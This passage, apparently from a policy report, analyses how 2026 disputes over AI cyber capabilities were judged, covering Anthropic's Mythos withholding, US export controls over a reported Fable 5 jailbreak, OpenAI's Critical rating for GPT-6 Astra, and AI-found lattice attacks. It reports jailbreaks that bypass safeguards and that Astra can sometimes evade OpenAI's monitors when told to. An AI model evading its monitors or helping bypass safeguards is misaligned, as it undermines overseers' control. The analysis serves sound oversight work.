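One confirmed success shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it works. If an attack works once in a thousand attempts, someone who tries it a thousand times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and the public may hear only about the success. Anthropic's espionage report gave a partial denominator for a success rate, about 30 targets, but only for one group. Nobody knows how many other groups tried something similar and failed.

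Incidents also lack a control to show what the same attackers could have done without AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of each operation. One case involves a group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage operation that was breaking into governments well before these models existed. The group used AI at every stage, and Anthropic identified more than 20 targets. This shows heavy use of AI, but some of the break-ins would probably have happened without it.

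Nobody can rerun an incident to see whether it would turn out the same way, though similar incidents make it less likely that the first was a fluke. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report from August in which Meta, too, said that its AI had hacked another company. The cases involved different models, instructions and safeguards, so they can't be combined into a success rate the way repeated runs of one test can.

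Anthropic's September report is easier to check than the 2025 report because it includes indicators of compromise, and because Microsoft had independently described some of the Russian group's methods in July. Outsiders can therefore compare at least part of one case with another company's evidence.

The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cyber cases all involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce what Fable and Mythos can do for an attacker. But access to them was restricted for part of that time, and misuse that Anthropic failed to detect would not appear in the report.

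These cases count against Saxe's expectation that attackers would mostly avoid closed models. One group of criminals used a victim's stolen access to an AI service for about three weeks. But the report can't show whether attackers prefer closed models to open ones, because it covers only Claude. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so the number of cases it publishes is a poor guide to whether AI-assisted attacks are becoming more common.

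## How disputed claims have been checked and decided

People who have to decide on access to a model can't wait until real attacks are well documented. In 2026 Anthropic, the US government and OpenAI each acted on a disputed claim about what a model could do or what its safeguards would stop. A group of cryptographers also had two weeks to judge whether a model's discovery threatened the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The four groups settled for very different amounts of evidence.

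### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a general release. As evidence, the company offered test scores, detailed accounts of some patched flaws, outside reviewers' agreement with the model's severity ratings, and hashes of documents about still unpatched flaws.

The few who could check the claim against the model itself included Anthropic's staff, AISI and the companies in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic chose. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) puts the number of those companies at about 200 by June. Governments had to negotiate for access, and the EU was offered it in early June after weeks of talks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

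Anthropic made the decision alone, and it was not triggered by a score crossing a threshold. The 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy set formal thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research, but listed cyber operations only as an ability to investigate further. Outsiders therefore had no written rule for judging whether the decision was correct or predicting when Anthropic would change it. In June, Anthropic partly reversed the decision by releasing Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class. Fable 5 hands cybersecurity questions to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5, the same model without some of Fable 5's safeguards, for Glasswing members.

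Schneier and Lie had objected that the public saw only selected successes, and that a private company was choosing whose software to defend first. The first objection matters more for other people's decisions than for Anthropic's own. A company can decline to sell a product for a weak reason, and if Anthropic was wrong, most customers only waited two months. But a hospital deciding whether to move money into patching needed to know how often the model failed and how many false alarms it raised, and Anthropic had not published that. The second objection would apply even if the evidence were perfect. Stenberg, for example, never got his own access to Mythos, although a lot of software depends on curl.

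### The export controls of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, only a few days after Fable 5's public release, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic understood the government to be claiming that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

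Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, the company under the order. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided "only" verbal evidence of a possible bypass. Anthropic had also seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company found that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass.

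Anthropic's defence depends on the difference between universal and narrow jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak opens up a wide range of forbidden abilities, while a narrow one gets some help in particular circumstances. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said from the start that narrow ones would exist, as they do for every model on the market. It relied on monitoring to catch people who used them, and kept customers' data for 30 days for that purpose.

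GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, which is a good point about marginal risk but doesn't fully answer the government's worry. A technique that gets a strong model to find trivial flaws might also get it to find serious ones that weaker models would miss. The demonstration, as Anthropic described it, didn't establish whether this would happen. Someone could have tested this in a few days by using the same technique on harder code and comparing the results with those of GPT-5.5.

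The public heard the administration's side mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the order came. This was his belief after talking to people inside and outside government, and he denied that the order was related to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration. A source close to the White House told the news outlet Semafor that Amazon had reported the bypass. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, so it is hard to see what it would gain from a false alarm.

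Hardly anyone else could examine the case. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Chatham House points out that limits on foreign access also exclude other countries' safety institutes, which weakens the shared evidence governments need. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, so the order excluded one of the few outside bodies that knew them well.

The government then eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to earn this. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile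 truce.

In between, Anthropic had added a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong".

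This was the best evidence anyone produced in the affair, but a filter built to stop one known technique should do well against it, and that success is little evidence that the filter would stop techniques nobody has reported. CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to the same Commerce Department that was enforcing the controls, and Anthropic made CAISI's verdict public in its own words. If the verdict is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because its own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate.

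Lawyers objected mostly to the way the government had acted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the order. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to stop particular sales of chips to China but, according to Just Security, had never used one against all foreigners everywhere. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

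Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier company could release anything. Riegler and colleagues made a related criticism, that the order restricted the model alone even though the finding described a model, a prompt and a task together.

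Acting quickly on thin evidence can be reasonable if the action is easy to reverse and whoever acts shows the evidence later. If the bypass had been as dangerous as the government feared, a week spent on tests could have allowed serious harm, and the government did reverse the order after 18 days. But it never showed its evidence, so we can't tell whether it overreacted to a trivial finding or knew something that Anthropic did not.

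The dispute persuaded companies that they needed a common way to grade jailbreaks. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic said this when it restored access. In September, OpenAI wrote that it was working with industry partners on a shared rating system. With such a system, the government could at least have said how serious a bypass it thought it had found.

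### OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

OpenAI had a written rule to apply, its Preparedness Framework. It published the first version in December 2023, when no model came close to the abilities the framework describes. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either build zero-day exploits unaided for "many hardened real-world critical systems" or carry out whole attacks of a new kind on hardened targets.

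Companies define this kind of threshold differently. OpenAI's describes what the model can do, whereas the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its threshold on whether a model gives attackers enough uplift to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google's version is closer to what people fear, but it is harder to test because testers must estimate what attackers would have managed without the model.

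OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The most direct evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from long experiments in which OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of widely used, well-protected software and told it to break in. The experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra could use the web and run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

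- Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran code on the computer after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections that the public gets. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours.
- On an operating system, Astra found several unknown vulnerabilities and used one of them to give an ordinary user full control of the machine, all within 12 hours.

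OpenAI also reported that Astra broke 10 of 22 targets modelled on software inside OpenAI's systems, almost all of them through zero-days, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported that Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in at least one of four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

OpenAI gave less weight to Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench because it thinks memory may have inflated it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different old vulnerability, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built the newer version of the benchmark from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym isn't strictly comparable with the 17.5% that Mythos Preview scored with two hours per case, because OpenAI used an updated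 set of 869 cases with a token limit but no time limit.

Outsiders could examine parts of this, since anyone can run the public benchmarks and Irregular tested the model before release. But OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and the operating system to protect people who use them, so nobody else can repeat those experiments. OpenAI also doesn't say whether Astra failed against any other targets in the same series.

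OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it. Under the company's framework, a Critical rating determines how strong the safeguards have to be, and the company may release the model once it believes they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The public got Astra with its cyber abilities restricted, and a small group of testers got fuller access first. Anthropic had withheld a weaker model from the public five months earlier. The companies differed more over whether safeguards could contain such models than over how dangerous the models are, though Anthropic had also moved to a filtered public release by June.

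OpenAI assessed both the danger and its own safeguards, which is a fair objection, and much of its evidence for the safeguards comes from its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get round its refusals on cybersecurity, compared with 59% for Sol, before any filters were applied. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts and Astra never did. But OpenAI also acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

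Another objection is that the threshold is too vague to settle an argument. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one must be. For its biology tests, the company publishes numerical marks before it reaches a verdict, such as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It gives no such marks for cybersecurity, and it had retired the two tests it used for the lower High level because models had saturated them. OpenAI therefore fixed the threshold's wording years ahead but chose the tests for meeting it while it was already assessing Astra.

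Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict the first condition. According to the system card, however, only seven of Irregular's 226 challenges were in the hardest class. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would fail all seven about 6% of the time, so this result is fairly weak evidence of a limit. Irregular also ran its tests without internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra the web, dozens of assistants and more than a day. Still, someone who read "many hardened systems" strictly could argue that one browser and one operating system were too few for OpenAI to have shown that the condition was met.

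AISI's Zero Energy results, published on 1 December, bear mostly on the second condition, because the models had to find their own way through a hardened network. Constantin reports that AISI concluded the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI did not design the test, but AISI's confirmation for GPT-6 Astra was published almost three months after that model's release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before its launch.

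OpenAI had mixed incentives when rating the model's danger, since the rating meant some weeks of delay but also advertised how powerful the model was. With AISI's results added, the rating looks right, at least under the second condition. There is less evidence that the safeguards were good enough, and AISI's range test added none because AISI ran it with the safeguards off.

### The cryptographers and the lattice results

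The fourth dispute concerned mathematics. Much of today's encryption relies on problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so governments and companies are moving to new systems based on other problems. Several of these systems use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain problems about such a grid are easy to solve with the secret key but extremely hard without it. Two of the main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the standards faster but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

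On 30 November Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, far faster than anyone had thought possible for very large lattices. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) reports that rumours of a "bombshell" in encryption had circulated for days. Anthropic said that the result had no practical consequences for current security but lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices.

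Anthropic had earlier described how its researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a newer signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and to improve an attack on a cut-down version of the AES cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

The evidence this time was unusually good. Anthropic published four papers, and The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that their proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A reader who doubts Anthropic can run the checker. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, but that takes much less work than checking a long proof by hand. Because this settled the mathematics, cryptographers could focus on what the results meant for real systems.

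Several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts, had received the results on 16 November. The whole group published its verdict on the day of the announcement. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) states that, at the sizes the standards use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best known earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

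An attack can be a breakthrough in theory and useless in practice because the theory describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. The structured lattices here have two sizes, a degree *n* and a number of components *k*. For a fixed *k*, the new attack takes about *n*^(*c* log₂ *n*) steps, or 2^(*c*(log₂ *n*)²), where *c* is some constant. The exponent in the second form is 64*c* at *n* = 256 and 81*c* at *n* = 512, so doubling *n* raises it by only about 27%, whereas it would double the exponent of an exponential-time attack. For large enough *n*, the new attack therefore takes fewer steps than an exponential-time one.

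But *c* can be enormous, and it grows with *k*. The attack gains most as *n* grows, but the standards keep *n* at 256 and get more security by adding components. The panel estimated that even for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is itself far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

The panel, which could only advise, recommended continuing the move to the new systems, because delay would leave people relying longer on older ones that a quantum computer could break with far less effort. It advised users to choose the highest security level they can support, to combine systems based on different mathematics, and to build software so that one system can quickly replace another. It also wanted NIST to standardise more alternatives. NIST assessed the results and said on 3 December, in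 its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, that it remained confident in its standards. The security firm Trail of Bits separately reached the same conclusion. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, wrote that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

The verdict is less final than the proofs. The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and it can't say whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break real systems. It also used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate that computation, and nobody has machine-checked the estimate. The missing check probably doesn't matter now, because the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a trillion trillion (about 2⁸⁰) without changing the conclusion, but it would matter if a better attack came close to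 being practical.

Anthropic also reported that it had found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system. No proof can support this claim, and a failed search means little unless we know how hard somebody searched. The panel asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. Interpreting counts of vulnerabilities requires the same information.

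The proofs establish that the algorithm works, but not who discovered it or how much help the model had. Outsiders depend on Anthropic for the claim that a Claude model made the discovery, as they do for the hashed vulnerability reports.

### How the cases compare

| | Mythos Preview | Export controls | "Critical" rating | Lattice results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | US Commerce Department | OpenAI | NIST and users, with the panel's advice |
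| Who could examine the evidence | Anthropic, its chosen partners, AISI | The government, Anthropic and Amazon | OpenAI, with outside tests by Irregular and AISI | Some of the panel two weeks early, then anyone |
| Could outsiders repeat it? | Mostly not, while flaws stayed secret | No | The public benchmarks, but not the expert-led tests | Yes for the proofs, with more work for the cost estimate |
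| Independent check before the decision | None published | None published before the order, CAISI before its withdrawal | Irregular | The panel |
| Threshold fixed in advance | None for cyber | None made public | Yes, but with no numerical mark | Yes, in the standards' security levels |

More serious decisions did not rest on more public evidence. The order that cut off hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, had the least public evidence behind it. The lattice results had the most, and the advice that followed was to continue as before.

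Cryptographers had two advantages that people who test models usually lack. First, a proof can be published without helping attackers, at least when the attack is this far from practical, whereas a working exploit for an unpatched browser can't. Second, they already agreed on what would count as a break. Years earlier, NIST had defined the standards' security levels in terms of the effort needed to break well-known ciphers and hash functions, so the panel could compare the effort the attack required with a figure that nobody had chosen with Anthropic in mind.

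Among the other three cases, OpenAI's threshold comes closest to this. It constrained the company, which announced its doubts in August, paused some work and accepted a label it could have argued its way out of. It is less useful for settling disputes with outsiders, because two honest people could read Irregular's results and disagree about whether Astra had passed.

The testers also differed in how independent they were. Irregular tests models as OpenAI's partner, CAISI answers to the department that had imposed the export controls, and AISI needs developers to give it models. None of these ties makes the results wrong, and it helps that the testers had different interests. AISI's support for the Critical rating is more convincing because Irregular and OpenAI had reached their findings with other tests. CAISI's result would be stronger evidence if someone outside the US government had also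 tested the filter and published the numbers.

The timing of outside tests mattered as much as their independence. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra after the companies had acted. A later outside test can correct the record and help with the next decision, but it can't stop a mistaken release. The cryptographers' case shows that a short private review can be enough if the evidence is well prepared. It probably also helped that Anthropic agreed with the panel about the practical effect. Nobody knows how the arrangement would have worked if they had disagreed.

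### The written standards

A public standard for cyber evaluations would have made each of these decisions easier to judge. Three sets of rules or guidance come close to providing one.

NIST published draft guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose of the test, how to run it, and how to analyse and report the results. Many of the arguments over scores in 2026 were about these matters, such as how many tokens a model got or whether two scores came from the same version of a test. The guidance is voluntary and deals with automated tests, so it can't help much with OpenAI's expert-led experiments or with trials on people. NIST's separate draft on uplift studies is still open for comment, and neither draft specifies what score should worry a government.

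The US government was due to set its own testing standards by August. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to voluntarily submit their models for 30 days of safety testing before release. Chatham House says the government reportedly cut this period from 90 days after lobbying. The export controls came ten days after the order, before the standards existed, and the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like a licensing system, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

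By the end of August there was still no public standard that outsiders could use. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, because models could learn the answers and attackers could learn the methods. Those reasons don't apply to the pass mark, the list of abilities under test or the procedure for a company that disagrees. Without that information, a developer can't prepare for the test and the public can't tell whether the government treats companies alike. Some people already suspected unequal treatment in June, when Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon.

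The EU has binding rules, but they leave most technical choices to companies. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The July 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists cyber offence as one of four such risks. Cyber offence here covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks much easier to carry out or much more damaging, for example by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities.

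The code requires several things that were missing in one or more of the cases above. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk in advance, based on what a model can do. Their evaluations must be rigorous and reproducible, and they must bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. But each company writes its own levels, so two companies could give the same model different ratings and both comply.

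The code also requires at least one level that the company's model hasn't yet reached. This could soon be a practical problem for OpenAI, which has signed the code. Both Astra models have already reached Critical, the highest level in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A much more capable successor would get the same label unless OpenAI adds another level.

The duties in the AI Act took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would let it examine a disputed claim without a company's invitation. In June, before the Commission had these powers, the EU spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos and then, according to Chatham House,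 lost it within days because of a US government order.
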